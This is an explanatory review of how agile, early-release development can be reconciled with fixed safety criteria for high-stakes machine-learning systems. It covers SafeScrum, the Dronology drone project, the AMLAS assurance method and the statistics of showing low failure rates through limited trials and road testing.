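# Agile release and fixed safety criteria for high-stakes machine-learning systems

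## What is the conflict between early release and fixed safety criteria?

Agile software development is a family of methods for building software in short cycles. Each cycle produces a working version that the team and its customers review and revise. Seventeen practitioners named the approach in 2001, in reaction to methods in which teams planned a whole system in advance and tested it only near the end. In the principles behind their Agile Manifesto, they put early and continuous delivery first, welcomed new requirements even late in a project, and called for working software every few weeks or months.

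Machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from example data instead of following hand-written rules, now help to diagnose patients, approve loans, inform prison sentences and steer cars. For uses like these, a regulator, a hospital or the maker may set a fixed safety criterion, which is a limit on harm that a version must meet before it is put to a given use and that nobody may trade for speed, cost or features. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly describes a safety-critical system as one in which safety "cannot be compromised for other design considerations".

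Agile teams release a first version early to find out what is wrong with it, but a fixed safety criterion requires that version to be acceptable before release. Whether a team can release early and still meet the criterion depends on what the criterion specifies and what kind of mistake the team hopes to learn from.

### Why teams release early

The case for early release rests on the claim that users reveal faults that planning misses. *Assumptions Underlying Agile Software Development Processes* (2014), a critical reading of the manifesto, traces the preference for frequent delivery to the fact that customers' needs change as they use a system. In *Building the Minimum Viable Product*, Ries (2009) warned entrepreneurs against developing a product in secret for five years, only to discover that customers do not want it. He gives the history behind this warning in *Minimum Viable Product*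 (2009), a post on his blog, Startup Lessons Learned. One of his companies took almost five years to launch, and the next, IMVU, took six months. On another occasion, his team spent two weeks on a feature that nobody wanted. He thinks even that was far too long, since a trial advertisement would have shown the lack of interest sooner.

Ries's remedy is the minimum viable product, the simplest version that a team can put before users to learn from their response. To find it, he advises the team to take what it believes is the minimum and halve it three times, leaving one-eighth. Customers will complain about what is missing, and the team then builds what they ask for. The plan relies on early adopters, the enthusiasts who buy first, because they see where the product is going and forgive missing features.

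Ries argued that early adopters forgive missing features. Stanford's written summary of his talk makes a different claim, describing the early product as about one-eighth as *robust* as its makers would like. A dosing program that covers one drug instead of eight has fewer features, but one that covers all eight and often gets them wrong is a hazard. Ries's argument supports releasing only the first program.

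Agile methods, at least on paper, let scope change but hold quality fixed. In Scrum, a widely used agile framework, teams work in "sprints" of a month or less. Scrum Guides' *The 2020 Scrum Guide* (2020) lets a team renegotiate a sprint's scope as it learns more but requires that quality not decrease. Work that doesn't meet the team's "Definition of Done", a written list of quality measures, can't be released, so a team that runs short of time has to cut features.

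Machine learning makes that rule harder to follow. An ordinary feature is either in the release or out of it, but a model's quality is measured on a scale. A model that is right 96% of the time when the team wanted 99% still runs, demonstrates well and looks like a finished increment. The team also can't schedule the remaining improvement, because it depends on experiments that may fail. *Agile Management for Machine Learning* (2025), a literature survey, found eight agile management approaches adapted to machine-learning systems, including one that fits a full cycle of data-mining work into each sprint. Most of the papers it covers reported difficulties.

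### What safety asks for beyond a low error rate

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes, a definition meant to apply across engineering fields. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as how a model behaves on cases unlike its training data, where the probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

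Standard training methods address the first half of the definition. Let *h* be the model, *X* the facts of a case, *Y* the right answer and *L* a loss that grows with the model's error. The risk of the model is the average loss over all the cases the world might supply:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Developers cannot compute this, because they do not have all those cases. They have *m* examples, and they choose the model with the lowest average loss on those:

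R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(x_m), y_m)]

As the number of training examples, *m*, grows, the average loss on them converges on the expected loss, provided that the examples come from the same population as the cases the model will meet. Varshney objects that safety problems arise where this reasoning fails. The examples may come from a different population. Even if they come from the right one, they may include almost none of its rare cases, and the model's answers in those cases then reflect the assumptions built into the learning method rather than evidence. A deployed model also affects a finite number of people, sometimes only a handful, so the harm to them can far exceed the long-run average even when that average is as low as it can be.

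*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes an IBM project with two of these problems, neither of which a good average score would have revealed. IBM built a model to predict which employees would resign within six months. One pattern in the data predicted well but would soon stop holding, because it came from employees of acquired companies who were under contract to stay for a fixed period. The developers caught it because they had insisted on human-readable rules. The other problem was with unusual employees, such as one in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion. If nobody else in the data resembles such a person, the model's prediction is close to a guess, so the team sent these rare cases to a human.

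Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have very different standards for error. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, while safety engineers would like an error rate of one in a billion. Taken literally, those error rates differ by a factor of thirty to fifty million, though the comparison is rough because a wrong prediction inside a system need not cause an accident. Pappas's colleague Thomas Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers have mostly studied average-case performance, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case, a difference that more accuracy alone would not remove.

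### Where learning from errors works

Varshney sorted applications into two types. Type A applications support consequential decisions about people, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Type B applications make low-consequence predictions at large scale, such as which news story to put at the top of a web page or how far to compress the next few seconds of video. The types differ in their stakes (how severe, reversible and widespread the harm from an error would be) and in how much their developers can know.

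A news site can train a model on billions of data points and then run an A/B test, which shows two versions to different readers and compares the clicks. The wrong headline wastes only a moment of a reader's time, and the reader comes back the next day to a better page. Errors are also frequent enough that the site soon has a good estimate of the average. It is therefore sensible for the site to release a mediocre version and improve it from use.

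Every part of that arrangement fails for a sentencing tool. The developer would be learning from errors that can keep people in prison for years. The tool makes comparatively few predictions, and it is often doubtful whether its training data represent the people now before the court. The developer cannot experiment, because no court would vary sentences at random to see who reoffends. Feedback is also slow and partial. A lender, for example, learns whether the applicants it approved repay but never whether the rejected ones would have, so its records cannot show which rejections were mistakes. Defendants also differ from Ries's forgiving early adopters because they did not choose the product and cannot expect to benefit from a later version.

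Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that applications with more harmful errors also tend to be more uncertain. This combination is especially bad for early release, because teams most need to learn from experience in applications where experience is scarce and gaining it can be harmful.

The two-way split is too simple. Varshney and Alemzadeh themselves replaced it with three groups: physical systems such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, decisions about people, and "data products" such as advertising and spam filters. They recognise that a biased advertisement might steer someone towards a worse-paid job, but consider this consequence too delayed and hypothetical to count as a safety issue. The textbook chapter *Safety* takes the opposite view, that developers outside the traditional safety-critical fields are mistaken to ignore safety, and gives the example of machine-curated social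 media feeds that contribute to mental health problems. The chapter's view is more convincing, because a small chance of harm to each of hundreds of millions of users adds up to substantial harm, and slow harm still counts. The contrast between Type A and Type B still describes where trial and error is easy and informative, but it does not justify assuming that a large-scale product is harmless.

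### What a fixed criterion leaves free

A system can meet a fixed safety criterion and still carry some risk. The National Academies define safety risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that context. This level varies widely between contexts. Varshney and Alemzadeh contrast hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles with tens in commercial aircraft. A fixed criterion is therefore one that is set for a given use before release and that the people working to a deadline cannot change.

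Suppose a hospital requires that software recommending doses of a blood thinner cause serious bleeding in no more than one patient in 100,000. The team has no latitude over that figure. It has a great deal over everything else:

- which features to include, so that the first version might handle one drug and leave out the rest;
- the date, which can slip until the evidence is good enough;
- the scope of use, which might exclude children and patients with kidney disease;
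- the number of patients exposed;
- the system's authority, from a suggestion that a pharmacist must approve to an order that takes effect by itself.

Frueh reports that Pappas describes the use of such freedom as ordinary safety engineering, in which engineers restrict the domain until they reach the required performance, whereas machine-learning researchers aim for a model that works everywhere. But scope and authority help define a use, so a team that adds children or removes the pharmacist has created a new use and must show that the system meets the criterion for that use.

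Tolerable risk depends on the stage of development, as the National Academies acknowledge. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today, but they accepted them for themselves, which is different from accepting them on behalf of a patient. A body can set a looser limit for a particular use, such as flights by consenting test pilots, and still have a fixed criterion. But a team abandons its criterion if it decides in the last week before launch that the limit was too strict.

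Agile writing tends to conflate iteration, which means producing a new version and inspecting it, with release, which means letting a version affect real people. Scrum allows a team to go through fifty cycles on recorded cases and in simulation before the software is used on a patient. The 2017 edition of the guide, as quoted in a Scrum.org comparison titled *"potentially releasable" vs. "Commitment: Definition of Done"*, required each increment to be usable whether or not anyone decided to release it. A team can write the safety criterion into the Definition of Done, but how much protection this gives depends on who has authority over the definition. Under the Scrum Guides text, an organisation's standard binds every team as a minimum, but where no such standard exists, the team writes its own definition and reviews it after every sprint.

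*Assumptions Underlying Agile Software Development Processes* doubts that informal reviews and code tests suffice when a fault could deliver a fatal dose of x-rays. It recommends adding formal specification and rigorous test coverage for the critical parts, and does not find agile and formal methods incompatible. Critics add that short cycles can scatter responsibility for safety across many small decisions, which is a problem of how teams organise their work. A harder problem is that fixed criteria require evidence before release, but the most convincing evidence on some questions, such as how the model treats patients unlike those in its records, comes from real use.

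### Total harm and individual risk

The usual compromise is to release to a few people at first. Some arithmetic shows how much that buys. For a system whose output a person reviews, the expected number of harms is

expected harm = cases × error rate × share of errors that review misses × share of missed errors that cause harm

If a system errs in 1% of cases, reviewers miss 10% of the errors, and 10% of the missed errors injure someone, the chance of injury is 0.0001 per case, or 1 in 10,000. The expected number of injuries is 0.1 in a trial of 1,000 cases, or an average of one in every ten such trials, and 100 in a full release covering a million cases. If each person accounts for one case, each person's risk is the same in the trial and the full release.

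| Change from the starting figures | Cases | Expected harms | Risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| None | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Better model: 0.1% errors | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Better review: 1% of errors missed | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lower severity: 1% of missed errors harm | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

Limiting the number of people in a trial reduces the total harm but not the risk to each patient. Only a better model, better review or a use in which errors do less damage can lower that risk. Whether a small release can meet a safety criterion therefore depends on whether the criterion limits total harm or individual risk. A limit of one expected injury over the whole trial would allow the 1,000-case release but not the million-case one. Both releases exceed the hospital's limit of one patient in 100,000 by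 a factor of ten.

The formula covers only the first half of Varshney's definition because it treats its factors as known. A small release limits the harm if an estimate is wrong. If the true error rate turns out to be 5%, the trial's expected harm rises from 0.1 to 0.5, while a full release's would rise from 100 to 500 before anyone could stop it.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also an average, and it may not be the risk that any patient faces. Suppose half of the errors fall on the 2% of patients who least resemble the training data. Their error rate is then 25%, and with the same review and severity their risk is 1 in 400. For everyone else it is about 1 in 20,000. Reviewers may also do worse on the unusual cases, which would raise the risk for those patients above 1 in 400.

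## Can a team work in short iterations and still meet a safety standard?

Agile teams would work in cycles of a few weeks to lower the risk to each patient. Safety engineers have usually done this in one long pass, often following the V-model, which pairs each stage of design with a later stage of testing. They settle the requirements, analyse the hazards, design, build and test, and at every stage they write documents for inspectors.

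Safety standards leave some room for short iterations. *A Conceptual Model of Agile Software Development in a Safety-Critical Context* (Heeager and Nielsen, 2018) reviewed 51 papers and found that regulatory standards do not prescribe a particular life cycle. They do constrain the order of some work and who does it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device makers to document software requirements before implementing them. The European railway standard EN 50128 requires the developer and the tester to be different people.

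The safety case is a bigger obstacle. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Engineers normally write it for a complete system. If an agile team changes a requirement in week nine, the change may undermine evidence the team gathered in week three.

### How agile methods changed to fit

SafeScrum, which Tor Stålhane and colleagues proposed in 2012, combines Scrum with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. It splits the backlog, the team's ordered list of work, into functional requirements, which can change often, and safety requirements, which the team keeps as stable as it can. The team also updates the documentation as a separate activity in every sprint, so that this work doesn't pile up at the end.

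Wang, Ramadani and Wagner (2017), in *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems*, extended this approach into S-Scrum, which repeats a hazard analysis in each sprint. Traditional hazard analysis starts from a complete design, which an agile team doesn't have. S-Scrum uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which engineers start with a rough architecture and look for unsafe control actions, such as a parking system continuing to drive when it should stop. They can repeat the analysis as they add detail to the architecture.

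Some evidence also suggests that the first hazard analysis is never enough. In Doss and Kelly's survey of 31 practitioners, half reported that the analysis at the start of a project did not always identify safety problems early. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser cite this survey in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* and had the same experience with Dronology, their system for controlling small drones in emergencies. They found many new hazards only when they flew the drones and talked to firefighters.

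### One sprint in the Dronology project

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser call their process SafetyScrum, which is easy to confuse with SafeScrum. They used it for three sprints to prepare for a public river-rescue demonstration in April 2018. The steps of a sprint are listed below, with examples from those sprints and from elsewhere in the project.

Before the sprint, the team lists what could go wrong. For the river rescue, six people listed 66 potential hazards in about two and a half hours. They left most hardware failures and freak events, such as a broken propeller or a collision with a goose, to pre-flight checks or to outside bodies like the police. They chose 12 of the remaining hazards to address during the three sprints.

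The team then writes safety stories, which are short requirements that, if met, prevent a hazard or reduce its effects, and adds them to the backlog alongside the ordinary features. One required drones that take off together to follow a choreographed pattern, so that they don't collide. SafetyScrum requires a design before anyone picks up the task, so that other people can judge whether it deals with the hazard, whereas an ordinary agile team would leave the details until then. In this design, each drone climbs to its own altitude, at least four metres from the others', and hovers there until all of them are in position. They then fly to their routes. Seven safety stories produced 34 such design decisions.

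Developers link each safety story to its hazard and to the design decisions and code that implement it. Much of this takes little effort because they can tag each code change with an identifier. Someone who edits the code a year later can follow the link to see which hazard that code was meant to prevent.

The team then plans its sprints. It tries to schedule a feature close to the safety stories it depends on, since a version that has the feature without those stories is unsafe. It also needs to leave time for testing. The Dronology team estimated 90 points of effort across the three sprints, with 42 for development and 48 for testing.

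The sprint begins with a second hazard analysis, limited to the work planned for it. This proved useful when rescuers asked to launch drones from a boat. That feature looked harmless alone, as did Dronology's existing command to send a drone back to its launch coordinates. But with both, a drone would land in the river if the boat had moved, and even if it hadn't, a small positioning error could bring the drone down on somebody aboard. The team allowed launches from the boat, moved the return point to the river bank and postponed boat landings.

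Building and testing then reveal hazards that the meetings missed. In one test, a new operator took manual control with the throttle fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team recorded a new hazard and wrote a safety story requiring the drone to hover when a person takes over. Nobody had a good design yet, so the team added operator training to the safety case as a stopgap. The safety case grows like this throughout the sprint, as someone has to check after each new feature or fault whether the old argument still holds.

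At the end, the whole team reviews the version under a Safety Master, who is ultimately responsible for deciding whether it is safe to release. Any safety requirement that the working version doesn't yet meet is recorded as "safety debt".

The term "debt" is worrying because it suggests that a team can miss a fixed safety criterion now and meet it later. The team's approach was more sensible. Reliable collision avoidance took longer to build than simultaneous flight, so the team continued its field tests only on routes that did not overlap. This limited the system to a use for which the current version was safe enough. If the team had flown overlapping routes and promised to add reliable collision avoidance later, it would have broken the criterion, even if it had kept a careful record of the unfinished work.

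Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser designed the process and tested it on their own project, and they do not claim that it generalises. But they show that a team can learn a good deal about safety from short cycles without releasing anything to the public. They learned about one hazard when a drone fell, and they lost only that drone.

### What the studies measured

The S-Scrum study has quantitative results, but they come from a student project. Fourteen students at the University of Stuttgart built a "Smart Home" with a coffee machine, a smoke alarm and automatic parking, working in three-week sprints. They used ordinary Scrum for five sprints and then switched to S-Scrum. Wang and colleagues counted the results of the hazard analysis in the next two sprints.

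| | Sprint 6 | Sprint 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 6 | 10 |
| Hazards mitigated | 3 | 6 |
| Safety requirements written | 15 | 24 |
| Safety requirements accepted | 14 | 23 |
| Safety requirements rejected | 1 | 1 |

Almost every safety requirement passed, but three of six hazards remained unmitigated in the first of these sprints and four of ten in the second. A team that judged its progress by accepted requirements would have overestimated it.

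Wang and colleagues treat higher counts as a sign of better safety assurance, which is doubtful because the counts depend on how hard people look. In sprint 10, with a newly trained safety expert, the team completed the STPA analysis once instead of twice and found fewer safety requirements than in sprint 7. Finding more hazards could mean that the team was more careful or that the house was more dangerous. The study also has no baseline, because nobody collected safety data during the five sprints of ordinary Scrum.

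The study is more informative about problems in the process. Thirteen developers rated S-Scrum as slightly less agile than ordinary Scrum on most of 15 aspects, and much worse on the timing of planning. In interviews, developers complained that the safety expert worked in another room and at different hours. Some thought features mattered more than safety requirements, which often arrived too late to influence the design. The researchers then split the expert's job between a member of the development team and someone outside it, added a weekly safety meeting, and moved the first safety discussion ahead of sprint planning.

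The split also partly addressed a lack of independence. In sprints 6 and 7, one of the researchers had been both the safety expert and the product owner, who sets the team's priorities. After the change, the product owner still served as the external expert, so the same person was responsible for getting features built and for objecting to them.

Heeager and Nielsen (2020), in *Meshing Agile and Plan-Driven Development in Safety-Critical Software*, studied professionals and found less encouraging results. They conducted 27 interviews in two rounds over almost two years at a Danish pharmaceutical company that was developing a medical device under FDA rules. About half of the interviewees took part in both rounds, so the study covered fewer than 27 people. The software team, which grew to 30, worked in two-week sprints inside a V-model project of more than 100 people.

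The sprints went fairly well once the developers got used to them, but testing fell behind. The team's rules required a colleague to review each task, and required unit tests, which check small pieces of code, to cover every condition and decision before the task counted as complete. Developers postponed the tests and started on the next function, partly because some lacked the skills and partly because managers kept wanting new functions in the prototype to show senior management and marketing. The team never managed to deliver fully tested increments at the end of each sprint. Later system tests caught errors, but at that stage the regulations demand a slower and more formal correction procedure. These problems do not show that the finished device was unsafe.

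Literature reviews cover many papers, but much of what they count is opinion. For *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (2018), Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues narrowed 1,986 search results to 34 papers with some empirical or industrial content, and held a workshop with experts from six large Swedish companies. Five papers mentioned lower costs as a benefit, four mentioned better quality and three mentioned a better safety culture. Nine named the heavy demand for documentation as a challenge, and nine named planning in advance. These counts don't show how large a benefit is, or whether it is real. Heeager and Nielsen's earlier review found many challenges but few proven solutions, and 17 of its 51 papers were theoretical comparisons or essays without a specific case.

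The two reviews, the student project and the Danish case did not measure accidents or injuries. A single project could hardly have done so, since serious accidents are too rare to show up in a year of one team's work. Agile teams can produce the hazard analyses, traceable requirements and test records that standards require, with some loss of speed, but these studies don't establish whether the resulting products hurt fewer people. They also give no evidence that the V-model does better.

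### Does agile work scatter responsibility?

Kelts and Sharma (2023), in *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety*, think the problem is more fundamental than missing procedures. Without serious changes, they write, agile is "a recipe for algorithmic disaster". Their argument starts with how agile divides labour. Each developer takes a small task and reports on it daily, and pay and promotion depend on finishing such tasks quickly. Information that might raise concerns about the whole product stays with whoever saw it. Choices that look fine separately can combine badly, and nobody notices if the choices aren't written down.

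Kelts and Sharma also doubt that the usual safeguards can help. A team can assess a system's impact only if it knows the final use, which keeps changing in agile work. An audit needs records of past decisions, which agile teams dislike keeping. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points, may expose a deep flaw, but a team facing a deadline will patch the symptom. They accept, however, that frequent review reveals problems earlier than waterfall development would.

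Their essay draws on research about bias in companies and on the software industry's incentives, but does not examine particular teams. The studies above allow a partial test of its argument.

The S-Scrum project supports what they say about responsibility. Some developers ranked features above safety, and the one person whose job was safety was often absent. The Danish team had a related problem because management would not spare anyone from marketing to be product owner. The role fell to the software architect, who had neither the knowledge nor the authority for it. These cases suggest that creating a role helps only if its holder is present and has power over the release. Dronology's Safety Master has that power on paper. The "ethics owners" Kelts and Sharma propose for every team would need it too.

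The objection about documentation is weaker, at least under regulation. The Danish team spent a great deal of time on documents, but hardly anyone read them. Developers wrote them to satisfy the FDA, then coordinated through morning meetings and a task board, even on safety issues. The hazard analysis sat near the top of a strict hierarchy of documents that were very hard to change, so the team was slowest to update the documents that mattered most for safety with what it had learned. More documentation would not have fixed this. Dronology's links between hazards and code are more promising because developers use them in their daily work.

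Kelts and Sharma's strongest point is about quick fixes. As they would predict, the Danish developers put new functions ahead of tests. But agile rules required them to test every increment, and managers used to testing at the end of a project gave them little time to do it. The pressure came from people who wanted a demonstration, and a waterfall team would have felt it too. Short cycles may add to this pressure by providing an occasion for a demonstration every two weeks.

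These cases only partly answer Kelts and Sharma. The Danish team had a regulator, and the students and the drone team had safety researchers among their leaders. Kelts and Sharma write about technology companies where, in 2023, most AI products faced no such requirement. Without the FDA, the Danish team might well have stopped writing documents it found useless.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

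The methods so far assume that someone can write down what the software should do and point to the code that does it. In Dronology, a story about safe take-off led to a rule about four metres of separation, which led to particular lines of code. Nobody can do the same for a program that recognises stop signs. A person knows a stop sign on sight but cannot list every arrangement of pixels that shows one, and a single high-definition video frame contains more than six million values.

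In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe how machine-learning teams use representative data sets in place of detailed software specifications. Anything missing from the data is therefore missing from the specification, with no obvious sign that it was left out.

Machine learning creates two problems for agile safety methods. First, a team has to trace each hazard to the data and test results instead of to a line of code, because no line recognises stop signs. Second, retraining usually changes what the system has already learned. Heeager and Nielsen concluded in their review that incremental development, which adds new parts, suits safety-critical work better than repeatedly reworking old ones. If a team adds pictures of snow-covered signs, training adjusts the same parameters used to recognise signs in sunshine, so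 evidence about sunny days may no longer hold.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues propose Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building a safety case for a learned component while the team develops it. Their running example is a detector that finds and reads road signs for a self-driving car.

1. **Scoping.** The team starts with the hazards of the whole car and sets out what the detector does in it and where the car will drive. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. Reading a sign correctly but placing it wrongly can be just as bad, since a car that obeys a sign meant for the motorway exit might stop on the main carriageway.
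2. **Requirements.** The team translates the car's safety requirements into ones that a model can meet or fail, and argues that the two are equivalent. "Stop at stop signs" might become a maximum share of signs missed at a given distance, in rain as well as in sun.
3. **Data management.** The team sets requirements for the data that it uses to train, validate and test the model, and shows that the data meet them. For a car that will drive in winter, these would include snow.
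4. **Model learning.** The team trains candidate models and justifies the way it built them.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the chosen model on inputs that were not in the training data, to see whether it still meets the requirements from stage 2.
6. **Deployment.** The team checks that the car still meets its own safety requirements with the detector installed. Other parts of the car now affect the outcome, such as a database of nearby objects that has limited space and must merge or discard some of them.

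Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a template that links a claim to its context, assumptions and evidence. The team fills in the templates for its own system, and together they make up the safety case. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't apply can be dangerous. A completed template can look convincing even when its contents don't support the claim.

A team can work through the six stages of AMLAS in short cycles because it does the safety work in parallel with development and returns to earlier stages when it learns something. If verification shows that the detector fails in heavy rain, the team can tighten the requirement in stage 2, collect rainy images in stage 3 and train again. The team could spend several sprints on these steps without putting a car on the road.

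Under the National Academies' definition, risk depends on severity and context, which a single accuracy figure leaves out. A detector that confuses 30 and 60 mph signs could have the same accuracy as one that confuses two kinds of parking sign, and only someone who knows about the car can say which error matters. Machine-learning and safety engineers therefore have to work together in the first two stages of AMLAS to translate the system's safety needs into requirements for the model. A mistake in this translation would pass through all the later stages, because the team would be carefully testing the model against the wrong requirement.

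AMLAS is mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues do not intend it for large language models. They report applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace. Like the agile methods, AMLAS mainly offers a well-organised argument, and its effect on accidents is unknown.

### The minimum viable model

Recent agile methods for machine learning, by contrast, start with a model of limited scope. The survey *Agile Management for Machine Learning* includes the minimum viable model among its practices, as the machine-learning counterpart of Ries's minimum viable product. For road signs, that might be a detector that handles the most common signs in daylight.

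"Viable" here means useful enough to justify more work, whereas AMLAS derives its threshold from what could injure someone. A model can easily pass the first test and fail the second. A detector that reads 95% of signs after two weeks would satisfy most teams, but it is unfit to control a car if the 5% it misses includes most stop signs in the rain.

The two approaches are compatible as long as only the team uses the minimum viable model. Building one early is probably the easiest way to find out where the requirements are wrong. Testing it on recorded footage would show within days that rain is a problem, and the team could add rain to its requirements before spending a year on data. The same errors would put people at risk if the model were steering a car, so the team needs the evidence from all six stages before it lets the model drive. Recorded footage can supply much of that evidence,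 but it cannot show how traffic responds when the car brakes for a sign that isn't there.

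## How much safety can a limited release demonstrate?

When recorded cases leave questions open, a team can release the system to a few people and watch for harm. If nobody is harmed, that is some evidence of safety. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of cases, and a strict criterion can require more cases than a limited release will contain.

### What a clean trial is worth

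Suppose that a system causes harm with probability *p* in each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long run without harm is very unlikely.

Statisticians commonly set the threshold for such luck at 5%. They reject any value of p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

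(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If one failure occurs in n cases, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, because it is then the failure rate at which the chance of seeing at most one failure is 5%.

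| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 4.7 million |

The hospital that tolerates serious bleeding in one patient in 100,000 would need about 300,000 patients with no cases to support that limit. A trial of 1,000 patients with no cases supports a limit of only 1 in 333. Software that harmed one patient in 10,000, ten times the hospital's limit, would still have a 90% chance of harming no one in that trial, so the trial can hardly distinguish it from software that meets the limit. The trial would almost certainly expose software that harmed one patient in 100.

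The 95% means that a system over the limit will fail the test at least 95% of the time. Passing does not by itself mean a system has a 95% chance of being within the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

### Driving to a safety record

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a maker would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

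More common harms are much easier to study. The same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles, by driving 3.9 million injury-free miles, which would take two months. For reported crashes, it would need 1.6 million crash-free miles, or about one month.

These figures assume a perfect record, so they are minimums. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. For cars only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

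A maker can shorten the wait by using more cars, and 10,000 of them could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But 10,000 cars on public roads are no longer a limited release, and the public would face the risk before the maker had the evidence meant to rule it out. Kalra and Paddock conclude that makers cannot simply "drive their way to safety" and need other methods alongside test driving. Even then, Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty to remain.

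### Failure rates that no test can reach

Aviation engineers met the same problem decades earlier. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate this under the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. Yet the requirement is not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

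They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer should give the system even odds of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only a one-in-eleven chance of running another 10,000. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of observation first. Better statistical methods cannot make up for this lack of evidence.

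An agile team can fix the faults that testing reveals, but each round of fixes tends to help less. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and are fixed first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give failure data from a command and control system that developers debugged this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

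A good development process is also weak evidence of safety. If a method has produced n successes in n comparable projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, far short of near-certainty, and few developers have eight comparable projects. Running several independently written programs side by side helps, but less than it seems, because different programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining all this evidence lets an assessor justify a higher level of safety, but not one failure in a billion hours.

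Littlewood and Strigini more practically suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such software. Under UK nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could not assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. The rest of the plant's safety had to come from separate protection. Testing can demonstrate a limit of 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000 failure-free demands.

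### Using what engineers already know

Before releasing a self-driving car, engineers simulate it, check parts of its design and drive it on closed tracks. An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to take this evidence into account, by assigning probabilities to the possible failure rates before the trial and revising them using the results.

The hard part is choosing the starting probabilities, called the prior. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no engineer can justify that much detail. Assessors often choose a prior because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. This choice can determine the answer when there are no failures to learn from, although it would barely matter if there were thousands.

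Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to keep hidden optimism out of the prior. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

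In their driving example, a maker is 90% confident before road testing that its cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. It assumes nothing about the remaining 10% of probability, except that no car can be perfectly safe. How many miles without a death would make it 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers?

The pessimistic prior puts the whole 10% on cars that are only just worse than human drivers. Far worse cars would probably have killed someone during the test, so a clean record would count heavily against them. Cars that barely miss the standard are much harder to rule out. The calculation then compares two death rates, the human rate p and the maker's goal ε, which is a hundredth of p. Each clean mile favours the safer cars slightly, and after n miles

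odds after = odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

The maker starts with odds of 9 to 1 that its cars are safe enough and needs 19 to 1, so the miles driven without a fatality have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

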